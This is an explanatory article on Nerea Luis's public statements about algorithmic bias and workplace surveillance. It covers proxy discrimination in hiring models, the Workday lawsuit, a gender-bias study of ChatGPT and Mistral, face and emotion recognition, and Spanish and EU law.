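# Nerea Luis on algorithmic bias and the social impact of AI

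## Who is Nerea Luis, and where has she spoken about bias?

Nerea Luis Mingueza, usually known as Nerea Luis, is a Spanish computer scientist. She advises companies on artificial intelligence and explains it to the general public on television, on the radio and in children's books. One of her subjects is algorithmic bias, a systematic tendency of an AI system to treat one group of people worse than another without good reason, as when a recruitment program ranks women below equally qualified men. She does not research bias and has written little about it. Her main text on the subject is a November 2024 article about AI and the surveillance of workers, which covers bias as one of several concerns.

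### Career

Luis went to a planning research group at the Universidad Carlos III de Madrid in 2012, asking to work with robots, and decided at the end of 2014 to do a doctorate in artificial intelligence, according to the acknowledgements of her thesis, *Plan Merging via Plan Reuse* (Luis Mingueza, 2019). She spent four months of 2016 at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh under the roboticist Manuela Veloso. Her thesis is dated 20 May 2019.

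Published descriptions of Luis's doctorate disagree. The byline of the 2024 article describes her as a doctor in quantum computing. EuroPython's *Nerea Luis* (2025), a conference biography, lists a PhD in computer science, and 4YFN's *Nerea Luis Mingueza*, from a start-up event in Barcelona, lists one in artificial intelligence. The thesis supports the last two descriptions. Its title page gives the degree as Computer Science and Technology, and its subject is multi-agent planning, a branch of AI. Quantum computing appears nowhere in its list of chapters, so the byline is mistaken. Luis and her two supervisors published the central part of the thesis in a journal as *Plan merging by reuse for multi-agent planning* (Luis, Fernández and Borrajo, 2019).

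Multi-agent planning is the problem of how several agents, such as a team of robots, can reach a set of goals together without getting in each other's way. Luis's program, PMR, first assigns goals to agents, and each chosen agent then makes its own plan. PMR merges these plans and checks whether the result is valid. Often it isn't, for example because two robots need the same corridor at the same moment. PMR then repairs the merged plan, keeping what it can. Luis wrote a second program, RRPT, to do this repair. At each step, RRPT randomly chooses whether to reuse a piece of the old plan or run a new search.

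This work has little to do with bias. A planner of this kind works from a description of possible actions written by a person, so it has no record of past human decisions from which to learn prejudice. The other papers Luis lists in the thesis, on topics such as the video game StarCraft and mining opinions from text, do not study discrimination either. Her experience with systems that do raise the problem comes mostly from industry. She worked at Sngular, a Spanish technology company, first as a data engineer and later as head of its AI team, and led projects on software that processes human language and images. By November 2024 she was signing as an independent consultant. She also co-founded the company Lumi Labs.

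While working on her doctorate, Luis co-founded T3chFest, an annual technology festival. In a short text for the magazine *UNO*, she wrote that it had more than 2,000 participants and 90 talks. In her thesis she thanks her fellow organisers and hopes the festival will make the technology sector more diverse and accessible. She also thanks a group of women with whom she had campaigned for more female voices to be heard. Her concern with who gets to build technology therefore predates anything she has written on how technology treats people. These are separate questions, since a diverse team can still build a biased model. In 2018 Ciencia en el Parlamento, an initiative that brings scientific evidence to Spain's Congress, picked her as one of its scientific advisers. Spain's royal household gave her the Order of Civil Merit in 2019, according to *Nerea Luis*, a biographical note in UNO Magazine.

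Nerea Luis is probably best known in Spain for her technology section on *Órbita Laika*, the science programme of the public broadcaster RTVE. She had completed three seasons by the time Martín (2025) wrote the publisher's classroom guide to Luis's children's book *La asombrosa era digital* ("The amazing digital age"). In *Comunicación científica para jóvenes*, Prieto-Arosa, Castellanos-Pineda and Túñez-López studied the programme's TikTok and Instagram accounts and found a lack of connection with young people.

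### What a model learns, and what "bias" means

In *Mi primer libro sobre inteligencia artificial* ("My first book about artificial intelligence"), Luis tells small children that programming is like writing a recipe (Luis Mingueza, 2025). If a robot is to put the toys away in a box, somebody has to give it instructions step by step. Ordinary software works this way, but much of present-day AI uses models, which are programs whose behaviour is learned from examples, called training data, instead of being written out rule by rule.

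Martín, the guide that accompanies the book *Mi primer libro sobre inteligencia artificial*, has a quiz question on how an AI learns to recognise a cat. The right answer is that people show it thousands of photos of cats, in which the computer finds patterns. The following detail is not from the guide. Each photo carries a label, "cat" or "not a cat", and the model predicts which one applies. A training program compares the prediction with the label and slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model, so that its next prediction on a similar photo will be a little better. After many thousands of rounds, the model can label photos that were not used in training, even though nobody has programmed it to look for features such as whiskers.

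Barriere, a computer scientist at the Universidad de Chile, writes in *Sesgos fantásticos* that models of this kind tend to learn correlations between patterns in large collections of data. Those correlations may not be the ones the designer had in mind. If every cat in the photos sits on a sofa, the model may well learn to recognize sofas instead of cats, since nobody has told it to ignore the furniture.

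The same weakness can become algorithmic bias when the data describe people instead of cats. *Los sesgos algorítmicos* (2026), a short explainer from the research centre Inria Chile, gives the example of a recruitment model that learns from the CVs of white men who all went to one school. The model may then favour applicants who resemble them. The centre traces such bias to discriminatory archives, stereotypes and data that are too uniform, but also to the code itself and the criteria that developers choose for training.

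In the preface to *La asombrosa era digital*, Luis Mingueza (2025) describes AI as a field in which machines learn from us and make decisions that only humans could make before. In the version for younger children, the machines merely help us make decisions. The change is probably just a simplification, but whether the model or a person decides matters a good deal to anyone affected by a biased model. The phrase "learn from us" is apt, because training data on hiring or promotion are largely a record of what people did, good and bad.

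The word "bias" has a second, older meaning in statistics, and the two are easy to confuse (Spanish has the same trouble with *sesgo*). For a statistician, bias is systematic error: the average difference between what a model predicts and what is true. In symbols,

bias = E[prediction − true value],

where E stands for the average over all cases. Random errors, which fall sometimes above the truth and sometimes below, cancel out in that average. A bathroom scale that always shows two kilos too many has a bias of two kilos, and it is unfair to no one in particular.

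A model can be biased in one sense of the word but not the other. Suppose every worker in a warehouse packs 50 parcels an hour, half of the workers are women, and a model predicts each person's output. If it predicts 45 for everybody, its statistical bias is −5, but it puts no group below another. If it predicts 55 for every man and 45 for every woman, the errors cancel and the statistical bias across the workforce is zero, even though the model underestimates every woman. Calculating the error for each group separately reveals this difference, which an overall average can hide.

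Even that may fail if the model has to predict the marks that supervisors give instead of counting parcels, and the supervisors habitually mark women down. A model that reproduces those marks perfectly has no measurable error for men or for women. The marks are unfair, but the test uses them as the correct answers, so a more accurate model only copies the unfairness more closely.

The words "without good reason" also matter in the definition of algorithmic bias. A model that ranks applicants for a driver's job treats those without a driving licence worse if it puts them last, but it has a good reason to. What counts as a good reason is a legal and ethical question that can't be settled with a formula.

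Luis plainly uses "bias" to mean unfair treatment, not statistical error. In her 2024 article *La inteligencia artificial y los sistemas de vigilancia*, she writes of *sesgos* (biases) in the data from which systems learn, and two lines later of *prejuicios* (prejudices) of gender, race or any other condition. She does not define either word.

### Her public statements

Luis has mostly discussed AI in speech, and little of it exists as text. Besides *Órbita Laika*, she has worked for *Cuerpos Especiales*, a show on the radio station Europa FM. She also speaks regularly at conferences and teaches at technical and business schools. Martín points teachers to a January 2022 *Órbita Laika* podcast on whether we should fear artificial intelligence, with Luis as the computing expert, and to a television segment in which she shows how deepfakes (fabricated images or recordings of real people) work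 and how to avoid falling for them. She may well have said more about bias on air or on stage than in print. The written record doesn't reliably show how often she raises the subject, though it is a better guide to which claims she is willing to put her name to.

The record of Luis's comments on AI ethics begins with a group interview in the November 2023 issue of *TELOS*, the magazine of the Fundación Telefónica. For *Desafíos y oportunidades de la IA*, Sales asked six Spanish experts the same three questions, including which ethical challenges they saw in the advance of AI. Luis named intellectual property and the collection of training data, and did not mention bias. Óscar Corcho, a professor of AI at the Universidad Politécnica de Madrid, thought bias was the main ethical challenge. Jordi Torres spoke of algorithms that inherit biases from their training data, and Idoia Salazar spoke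 of discrimination where nobody has properly cleaned and reviewed the data. The six sets of answers appear side by side under one headline, so a reader could easily credit Luis with a remark of Corcho's.

Luis Mingueza writes about bias in her own words in the November 2024 article for DigitalES, an association of Spanish technology companies. The article is about five pages long and deals mainly with cameras, sensors and software that monitor employees, including systems that claim to read their emotions. She discusses bias in two places. In the first, she lists the uses of machine learning she finds most controversial, including hiring, performance evaluation and even dismissal, and warns that such systems can be opaque and biased and so lead to unfair decisions. In the second, a three-sentence paragraph on non-discrimination, she writes that AI systems can perpetuate biases in the data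 they learned from, which can lead to discrimination in hiring or evaluation, and that it is therefore essential to audit them.

Luis gives no cases, figures or studies in the article, and she words every claim about harm with "can" or "could". This is fairly normal for a short article for general readers, and the caution is to her credit, but the evidence has to come from elsewhere. The European Union paid for the article through NextGenerationEU, its pandemic recovery programme. A notice at the end attributes the views to her alone, not to the EU or the European Commission. Nothing in the text suggests that the funding shaped her argument.

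The publisher Anaya released the two children's books in January 2025. Martín summarizes the ethical side of *La asombrosa era digital* as saying that ethics is fundamental in AI so that machines make fair and safe decisions, and that we should not forget the economic interest of the companies behind them. If Martín's paraphrase is faithful to the book, it adds a point missing from the DigitalES article, where Luis addresses the employers who install monitoring systems and the firms that sell them hardly appear. Luis also spoke in 2025 at EuroPython, a conference for users of the programming language Python. EuroPython lists her talk on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, as "The Boom of Generative AI: realities, promises and awkward situations".

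Her most recent interview, Magisnet's *La IA personaliza el aprendizaje, pero no reemplaza el trato humano* (2026), is about schools. The education newspaper *Magisterio* published it on its website on 14 September 2026. The headline, taken from Luis's own words, means "AI personalises learning but does not replace human contact". The newspaper's summary presents her as in favour of using the benefits of the technology while keeping a critical eye on it. In 2024 she similarly told employers that AI could be a powerful ally for productivity and safety as long as they used it ethically and responsibly.

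## How does bias get into hiring tools and language models?

In her 2024 article, Luis Mingueza warns about bias in hiring and appraisal but doesn't explain how a model picks it up from its training data. She asks how anyone can make sure that automated decisions about workers are objective and fair, and she calls for clear regulation. But rules have to apply to something specific, and the data are only one possible source of bias. The people who build a hiring tool also decide what it predicts, what information it receives and how high an applicant has to score.

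### A model that copies past managers

The following example is fictional and isn't Luis's. A company received applications from 400 qualified men and 100 equally qualified women. Its managers hired 240 of the men (60%) and 30 of the women (30%). They hired nobody unqualified. The company trains a model on these records to predict whether a manager would hire an applicant. Each applicant's score is the share of similar past applicants whom the managers hired, and the company recommends everyone who scores above 0.5.

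If the records include sex, every qualified man scores 0.6 and every qualified woman 0.3. The tool recommends all of the men and none of the women, whereas the prejudiced managers hired 30 women.

The obvious remedy is to delete sex from the records. Suppose, however, that they still contain a proxy, a piece of data that reveals a trait such as sex even when the trait itself is gone. Here it could be a career break to look after children, which 80% of the women and 5% of the men have taken. That is 80 women and 20 men. If the managers paid attention only to sex and not to the break, they hired 24 of those women and 12 of those men. The model can no longer tell the two sexes apart, so it gives all 100 people the same score:

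score with a career break = (24 + 12) / 100 = 0.36

The other 20 women and 380 men have no break. The managers hired 6 of these women and 228 of these men:

score without a career break = (6 + 228) / 400 = 0.585

Only people without a career break pass the cut-off, so the tool recommends 20% of the qualified women and 95% of the qualified men. It also rejects 20 men for a career break that the managers never counted against them.

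| What the model receives | Scores of qualified applicants | Men recommended | Women recommended | Past decisions it predicts correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.60 (men), 0.30 (women) | 100% | 0% | 62% |
| Career break, but not sex | 0.585 (no break), 0.36 (break) | 95% | 20% | 59.6% |
| Neither | 0.54 (everyone) | 100% | 100% | 54% |

The last column shows why a developer might leave the proxy in. Developers commonly judge a model by how often its predictions match the records, and the fairest version in the table matches them least often. The other versions are more accurate only because they predict the managers' prejudice.

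The cut-off widens the gap between men and women. The managers hired women at half the rate of men, but the tool without the sex column recommends them at about a fifth of the rate, so Luis's word "perpetuate" is too mild. A lower cut-off of 0.35 would let every qualified applicant through, but that helps little if the company has time for only 100 interviews. If it picks at random among the highest scorers, none of whom has a career break, it will interview about 95 men and 5 women.

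The company's most important choice, made at the start, was to predict its managers' decisions rather than job performance. If equally qualified men and women do the job equally well, neither sex nor a career break helps to predict performance, so a tool that predicted it would give all the qualified applicants similar scores.

This is difficult in practice. The company has performance records only for the people it hired, 240 men and 30 women. One poor worker lowers the women's success rate by more than three percentage points but the men's by less than half a point, so the estimate for women is much less reliable. And if the company measures performance by the marks of supervisors who underrate women, like those in the warehouse described earlier, the success rates will reflect that prejudice.

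Appraisal, the other use Luis warns about, can also produce evidence that appears to support its own results. IE HR Center's *Sesgos en la IA*, a slide deck on bias in personnel software, gives the example of a system that rates some employees as high-potential. The company then offers them more opportunities, and their later progress seems to confirm the rating. The company can't tell from this data how their colleagues would have done with the same opportunities.

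### Why proxies are hard to remove

*Cinco formas de discriminación algorítmica* (Cervera and Obiol Anaya, 2025) points out that a postcode can stand in for ethnicity in ethnically segregated cities. In the middle of the twentieth century, banks and insurers in the United States withheld their services from areas with a large Black population, which let them get round laws against racial discrimination. A model can discriminate in the same way without anyone intending it, because training picks up whatever helps to predict the target.

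A model may also reconstruct a trait from a combination of details that each reveal little on their own, so that the proxy is no single item. Deleting suspicious columns one by one is then a poor defence. It can also remove information that an employer has a fair reason to want. For example, a long career break may indicate how recent a person's skills are.

Cervera and Obiol Anaya cite the legal scholars Prince and Schwarcz, who argue that proxy discrimination is practically inevitable. That seems too strong. In the example above, the career break is useful to the model only because the managers' decisions depended on sex. If the model were trained on enough data, with a target unrelated to sex, it would give the career break almost no weight. But employers rarely have such a target.

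### Amazon and Workday

The best-known real case is a recruiting tool that Amazon developed and later dropped. According to Cervera and Obiol Anaya, who retell a 2018 Reuters report, the tool learned from the CVs of people Amazon had hired over the previous ten years and rated applicants from one to five stars. It came to rate men higher. It marked down CVs that referred to women, as well as graduates of two women's universities, whose names served as a proxy for sex. Amazon's programmers removed the terms they had found, but this did not guarantee that the tool would be neutral. The choice of target was much the same as in the fictional company, and so was the result. This single case is weak evidence of how common the problem is, though.

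The main current case is a lawsuit against Workday, an American firm whose software many large employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley, a job seeker, sued the company in federal court in California in 2023, alleging that its screening discriminated by race, age and disability. The court has not yet ruled on whether it did, only on who can sue whom and for what.

In the 2023 interviews by Sales, Jordi Torres asked whether the creator of an algorithm or its user should answer for its failures. Workday makes the software that its customers use for hiring. According to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), the court rejected the argument that Workday was an "employment agency", because nothing showed that the firm recruited candidates. But the court accepted that Workday could count as an "agent" of its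 customers, since they had plausibly handed over to it their usual job of rejecting and advancing applicants.

In May 2025 the court allowed the age claim to go forward as a nationwide collective action for applicants aged 40 or over. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that Mobley only had to meet a low bar at this stage. On 22 June 2026, Judge Rita Lin refused to dismiss a claim that the software can screen out people through "proxy indicators" of disability and illness, such as gaps in employment history, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). She also held that California's anti-discrimination law can cover applicants elsewhere, because Workday allegedly took part in the unlawful conduct from its headquarters in the state.

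Workday calls the claims false. It told Reuters that its technology uses only job qualifications, not protected traits such as race, age or disability, and that it rigorously tests its products for harm to protected groups. Leaving out protected traits is a weak defence, because a model can still discriminate without them. The fictional company's model had no data on applicants' sex after the first version, but it still rejected 80% of the qualified women. The tests are a better defence, if their results are reliable.

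In the latest filings, dated 10 November 2026, Workday opposes the plaintiffs' request to sue as nationwide classes and asks the judge to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says that for the overwhelming majority of those people, there is no evidence that its AI features scored or ranked them. It also argues that the three features in dispute come from two companies, were trained on different data, and work only if a customer switches them on. Workday adds that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes in their statements, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a feature and the nearly 500 that had not.

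That last comparison is weaker than it looks. Most applications end in rejection or silence anyway, so finding both outcomes everywhere doesn't show whether older applicants got them more often where the software was on. That would require comparing rejection rates by age. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data from the case contain no ages. Not recording a trait prevents an employer from using it directly, but also makes it hard to check for proxies.

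Judge Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. The rulings so far have only let claims against the software's seller proceed, but some summaries of the case already claim more. IE HR Center, for example, says the courts have determined that companies can't shift responsibility onto software they have bought, which may well turn out to be the law.

### Language models

A language model, the kind of model behind a chatbot, learns from large amounts of text how to produce text of its own. It trains in the same way as the cat model described earlier, except that it predicts the next word in a passage instead of a label. The target is the word a person wrote, so the model can also learn the stereotypes in people's writing. If most passages about firefighters describe men, for example, the model will tend to continue a story about a firefighter with "he".

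In her 2023 answers to Sales, Luis named data collection and intellectual property but not bias. She saw some progress in Adobe Firefly, an image generator that she said learns only from freely usable images, but how to ask for permission and report a model's training sources still seemed to her far from settled. Her concern about intellectual property covered both people who want to claim authorship of what AI generates and those who want to complain when someone uses the tools for disinformation. In the same feature, Óscar Corcho called bias the main ethical challenge and traced it mostly to the training data. He wanted better techniques for explaining the results of opaque models, along with regulation that need not slow progress.

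Disclosing a model's training sources also matters for bias, although Luis doesn't make the connection. Suppose that nine out of ten firefighters in a chatbot's stories are men. Anyone can count them, but finding the cause requires knowing what the model learned from. If nine out of ten firefighters in the training texts are also men, the model has copied its sources. If the share there is only seven out of ten, something in the training has exaggerated it. The company may also have adjusted the model afterwards or given it hidden instructions. Each cause calls for a different repair, and outsiders who can't see the sources have to guess. Disclosure wouldn't solve everything, since Amazon's hiring tool was biased even though the company knew which CVs it had used.

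Spain's Women's Institute, the Instituto de las Mujeres, funded a study that did such counting. Carrillo Murcia, Vicente Ripoll and colleagues, in *Desarrollo de métodos de evaluación del sesgo de género en los chatbots*, tested ChatGPT and its French competitor Mistral in 2024, so their figures describe models that are now old. In Spanish, they asked for texts of about 100 words on ten people, among them someone who puts out fires, someone who works in nursing and someone who cleans other people's houses. The wording left the person's sex open. They made each request under four conditions:

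- with no further instruction
- with an instruction to avoid gender bias
- with an instruction to treat men and women equally and avoid traditional roles
- with an instruction to use traditional roles

Ten repetitions of everything gave 400 texts per chatbot. The researchers then counted the women among the protagonists and took 50% as the ideal.

With no further instruction, about 10% of the firefighters Mistral produced were women, while the cleaners and nursery workers were all or nearly all women. Either instruction against bias brought the share of women close to 50% for all ten requests. When the researchers asked for traditional roles, Mistral produced no female firefighters and no male nurses.

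ChatGPT reacted quite differently. With the instructions against bias, its results included more than 80% women among firefighters, more than 90% among civil engineers, and 100% among nurses and nursery workers. For most requests, it came closer to 50% without any instruction. The instructions raised the share of women among firefighters and engineers, which looks like overcorrection. Carrillo Murcia and colleagues infer instead that ChatGPT has strong internal filters that override whatever the user adds. That explanation fits the numbers less well, because such filters would have kept the results the same with and without the instructions.

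The scoring also has a weakness, because it counts a text that never reveals the protagonist's sex as half a woman and half a man. Mistral scored a perfect 50% for both aggressive and careful drivers, but ten texts that leave the sex open would give the same figure as five men and five women. A second measure, the Genbit score, partly makes up for this by measuring how closely the words of a text are associated with male or female terms. For Spanish, the researchers treat anything above 0.6 as biased. Across all ten requests combined, both chatbots exceeded 0.6 even under their best condition. Texts about mechanical engineering and programming did comparatively well, and those about nursing and cleaning did badly.

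In another part of the study, ChatGPT wrote eight teaching cases about conflicts at work, each between a man and a woman. Seven of the eight women felt frustrated and none of the men did, while six men and two women tried to dominate the other person. In all four cases with a boss and a subordinate, the woman was the boss. The wording of the prompts may explain this apparent exception to the stereotype, because one of the published prompts specified a *supervisora*, the feminine form of the word. Eight cases are also too few to support strong conclusions.

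A fair model should not always treat women and men the same. For example, the most common symptoms of a heart attack differ between the sexes. Carrillo Murcia and colleagues also had the chatbots play heart attack patients, and in the examples they print, Mistral described much the same symptoms for women and men until the prompt mentioned that symptoms can differ. Medical students who practise on such a patient may later miss a heart attack in a woman.

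The 2024 figures are evidence of stereotypes in stories, such as the male firefighter, and only indirectly of the discrimination in hiring that Luis warns about. They become relevant to hiring once an employer uses a language model to rank CVs. A direct test would submit the same CV twice with only the name changed, and compare the model's assessments over many such pairs. The bias may not always be against women, since a model that overcorrects, as ChatGPT did, could just as well disadvantage a man applying for an engineering job.

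## Why does she object to facial and emotion recognition at work?

In her 2024 article on workplace surveillance, Luis Mingueza is most critical of face recognition software, which identifies people from images of their faces, and emotion recognition software, which infers their feelings from the face, voice or other bodily signals.

### Her argument

Luis first describes how employers can measure workers' physical activity with wearable sensors, follow their location, and install cameras with face recognition. If people work from home, software can monitor their typing, record their screens and log which applications they use. Fast 5G mobile networks have sped all this up, she writes, because they carry large amounts of data in real time.

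She acknowledges employers' argument that following workers' movements can, in theory, prevent accidents and raise productivity. But she sees a considerable risk of excessive surveillance, lost privacy and oppressive workplaces, and she asks how far an employer can legitimately go. She sets no specific limit, such as places where cameras must be off, but she says workers' rights and human dignity should take priority over efficiency.

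Luis puts face and emotion recognition under one heading, "Caso de uso prohibido" ("prohibited use case"). She writes that both seriously threaten privacy and dignity, and that the EU wants strict limits on them at work because they could lead to discrimination or harm workers' well-being. She adds that emotion recognition is inaccurate, and that it is dangerous to judge people's productivity or behaviour by an estimate of how they feel.

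She doesn't explain how face recognition would discriminate. Neither the article nor her 2023 answers to Sales include the usual explanation, that it makes more mistakes with some groups than with others. When Sales asked about privacy, she talked about online services that may use people's uploaded documents to retrain their models.

### Unequal errors

The best-known evidence of unequal error is Gender Shades, a 2018 study by the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They collected 1,270 photos of members of parliament from three African and three European countries and sorted them by sex and skin tone. Three commercial programs then classified the person in each photo as a man or a woman. Each program misclassified at most 0.8% of the light-skinned men, according to the World Economic Forum's *AI facial recognition works better for white skin* (2018). For dark-skinned women,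 the error rates ran from just over 20% to 34.7%, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

These figures are old, and they describe a different task from the one Luis worries about. The MIT Media Lab's *Even when spotting gender, current face recognition tech works better* explains that Buolamwini tested gender classifiers. A program can mistake a woman for a man and still correctly match two photos of her, so the study is only indirect evidence about cameras that identify employees.

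The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests how well programs identify people by their faces. A 2019 NIST report found that false matches, in which a program takes two different people for the same person, were 10 to 100 times more likely for Black and Asian faces than for white ones. The gap varied greatly from one program to another, and it was much smaller for the opposite error, failing to recognise the right person. Tomorrow.City's *Facial recognition and combating crime* summarises these findings a little loosely, applying the range to errors in general.

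How much a false match rate matters depends on how an employer uses the software. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a warehouse camera films a visiting delivery driver and compares his face with those of 500 employees. If f is the chance of a false match in one comparison, and the comparisons are independent, then

chance of at least one false match = 1 − (1 − f)^500

With f at 1 in 100,000, the chance is 0.5%. If the driver belongs to a group for which f is 1 in 1,000, a hundred times higher, the chance is 39%, and the system may well record an employee as being somewhere he never was. A clocking-in terminal that compares each face only with the photo for one staff card makes a single comparison, so the higher rate gives a chance of 0.1%.

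Better software can make the risk small without making it equal. If both rates fell by a factor of 100, the driver's risk would drop from 39% to 0.5%, but it would still be about a hundred times that of other visitors. Valdivia García and Sánchez Monedero (2022) acknowledge in *Una introducción a la IA y la discriminación algorítmica para movimientos sociales* that error rates have fallen considerably, but they argue that the debate should not centre on them.

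### Surveillance that works

Most of Luis's objections to face recognition would still apply if it never made a mistake, because privacy and dignity suffer even when the camera recognises people correctly. In the 2023 interviews, Jordi Torres likewise described face recognition as precise and useful in some contexts, and worried about privacy for that reason. A camera that recognises everyone can record how long each person spends in the toilet, or who stops to talk to the union representative.

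Valdivia García and Sánchez Monedero wrote their report for AlgoRace, a Spanish anti-racist group that studies AI. One of their examples is RawData, a system that identifies seasonal farm workers by their faces and constantly monitors their tasks and location. Valdivia García and Sánchez Monedero concede that little is known about it, but they think it dehumanises working relations and sacrifices privacy to the productivity of large farms.

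More broadly, they argue that comparing error rates between racial groups captures only a small part of how racial discrimination works. In most of their cases, the powerful use AI on the powerless, as when employers use it on workers or states use it on migrants. They agree with researchers who would rather talk about power, historical oppression and working conditions than about bias. They quote a warning from European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, that regulators who rely on removing bias overlook how AI is reordering society.

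The farm's owner could replace the software with a version that recognises every worker equally well, but it would still watch them just as closely. Reducing the surveillance would mean switching the system off or limiting what it records. However, the authors' phrase "most cases" describes examples they picked to illustrate harm, so it isn't evidence of how AI is used in general. Error rates also still matter, whoever holds the power, because a worker whom the terminal keeps rejecting may lose pay.

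Luis largely escapes this criticism, since she gives surveillance far more space than bias. But she hardly discusses power. In her subtitle she writes of a delicate balance between innovation and protection, and she asks that workers be told what data their employer collects and why, but not that they be able to refuse or to negotiate through a union. A fruit picker on a three-month contract may fully understand the camera and still have no way to object to it.

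### Can software read feelings from a face?

Research supports Luis's claim that emotion recognition is inaccurate. In 2019, the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues reviewed the evidence on six emotions, including anger, fear and happiness. They found that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but that expressions of an emotion vary a great deal between cultures and situations, and the same facial movement can go with several emotions. Barrett has said that people scowl less than 30% of the time when they are angry.

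Reading anger back from a scowl is harder still. Suppose an employee is angry for 5% of the working day. She scowls for 30% of that time, and also for 5% of the rest of the day, because she is concentrating or the sun is in her eyes. (Apart from the 30%, the figures are invented.) The share of her scowling during which she is really angry is

(0.05 × 0.30) / (0.05 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.05) = 0.015 / 0.0625 = 24%

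Software that detected every scowl perfectly and reported each one as anger would therefore be wrong about three times out of four. It would also miss 70% of her anger.

Testing can hide this weakness, as it did with the supervisors' marks in the warehouse example. If other people chose the labels on the test photos, such as "angry" or "sad", a high score means only that the model agrees with those labels, which nobody has checked against how the people in the photos felt.

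A lie detector for border crossings had similar problems. It was part of iBorderCtrl, a project to which the EU gave more than €4.5 million, and it tried to tell from tiny facial movements whether travellers were lying. Valdivia García and Sánchez Monedero recount that the researchers trained a model on actors who played liars or honest travellers, and they call the project's underlying hypotheses pseudoscientific. An actor told to lie about a holiday has much less to fear than a real traveller, so his face may well move differently.

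Emotion recognition could become more accurate, perhaps by combining the face with the voice, heart rate and context, but that would make Luis's other criticism more pressing. Most people hide some irritation or boredom at work, and an employer that could reliably detect it would learn things employees chose to keep private. An employee who does her job well and is polite to customers has arguably given the employer everything it is paying for.

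### What the law prohibits

Luis's heading is half right. The AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. It has no general ban on face recognition at work. Some of its other prohibitions concern faces, such as the one on building face recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or security cameras, but none stops an employer from using face recognition to open a door. In the text below the heading, Luis writes more cautiously of restrictions and strict limits.

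She also calls the Act a proposal, which was out of date by November 2024. The regulation is dated 13 June 2024, as Cuadrado Gamarra (2024) notes in *Desafíos ético-jurídicos en el uso de Inteligencia Artificial para el tratamiento masivo*, and it entered into force that August. Her heading presents emotion recognition at work as prohibited, but the ban did not begin to apply to employers until three months later, on 2 February 2025.

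The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the main law governing face recognition at work. Biometric data are data from a person's body or behaviour, such as a face image, that can identify that person. Article 9 prohibits using such data to identify someone uniquely unless an exception applies. This rule doesn't cover ordinary video footage until software extracts identifying features from it.

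Two exceptions matter most to employers. One is the worker's explicit consent, which is doubtful when someone could lose their job for refusing. The other covers processing necessary to meet obligations under employment law, but only if legislation or a collective agreement authorises it and provides safeguards.

In Spain, the dispute is mostly about clocking in. A 2019 decree required employers to record working hours, and many companies installed fingerprint or face readers in response, according to Montesdeoca Suárez (2026). The Spanish data protection agency, the AEPD, took a strict view of such systems in a guide published in November 2023.

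The AEPD's *Resolución de archivo de actuaciones* deals with the use of facial recognition for clocking in at the port authority of the Bay of Cádiz. The port had used fingerprints since 2009 and switched to face readers in 2021 because of COVID-19. In July 2024 it told its staff about a cyberattack, and written requests for another way of clocking in followed in August and October. Theft of facial data is a serious risk because workers can't change their faces as they would a password. Luis's article covers this risk only in general terms, under data security.

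The AEPD investigated after a complaint and closed the case without a penalty, but it did not declare the system lawful. It said it was making an exception because the port had already scheduled and budgeted for a replacement that needs no biometric data, and it kept the option of acting later. In another case, involving the airline Iberia and a company called South, the AEPD recorded a statement that biometric clocking-in had been fully switched off since June 2025.

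The AEPD has since begun to accept biometrics for access control in certain contexts, if they are proportionate and the security is stronger, a change that the law firm ECIJA's *New AEPD legal report on the use of biometrics for access control* (2025) describes as a turning point. But the question came from Spain's state security forces, who wanted to control entry to their own premises, according to the AEPD's *Boletín Informativo Nº37* (2025). A police armoury has a better case for face recognition than an office that could hand out cards. In the same bulletin, the agency says it can already act against prohibited AI systems that process personal data, which would include an employer's emotion recognition software.

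### Brain data and neurorights

Luis briefly extends her argument to brain–computer interfaces, which measure brain activity and send the data to a computer. Employers could use them to check workers' focus, tiredness and emotional state. She sees serious risks of abuse and discrimination, and introduces "neurorights", proposed rights that would protect mental privacy and free will. She admits that opinions on these rights vary widely.

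She correctly names Chile as a country that has begun to legislate. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it. In 2023 its Supreme Court ordered the American company Emotiv to delete brain data it had collected from a former senator through a headset he had bought.

Two details in this passage are less convincing. Luis lists "protection against cognitive bias" among the neurorights, but cognitive bias is a flaw in human thinking. She probably meant algorithmic bias, which appears in the best-known list of neurorights, by the Spanish neurobiologist Rafael Yuste and his colleagues. She also cites infinite scroll, which keeps loading new posts on social media, as proof that technology can enter the mind. Infinite scroll influences behaviour, but it measures nothing in the brain.

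Her examples point to a gap in the AI Act's ban, though. The Act counts tiredness as a physical state, not an emotion, so the ban does not cover a headband that only measures how tired a worker is. Such a device could prevent a lorry driver from having a fatal crash, but in an office its readings could help a manager decide whose contract to renew. The employer would then have to justify using them under data protection law.

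## What does she ask of organisations that use AI, and would it work?

The EU's ban on emotion recognition at work covers only a small part of the software Luis Mingueza discussed in her 2024 article. She expects employers to keep using most of the rest, including hiring and appraisal tools, and sets conditions for its use.

### Her demands

Luis Mingueza asks employers to:

- tell workers which AI tools they use, how the tools process data and why
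- be completely transparent about their algorithms, and explain automated decisions in terms people can understand
- adopt clear policies, and train staff in the technology's benefits and risks and in their own rights
- put labour rights and human dignity before efficiency

She also considers audits essential, to make sure that AI systems don't reinforce prejudices of gender, race or any other condition.

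Some of these demands are easier to check than others. A works council can ask for the list of tools and see whether it gets one. "Dignity before efficiency" is much harder to check, since a company that logs every keystroke can still say it respects its staff.

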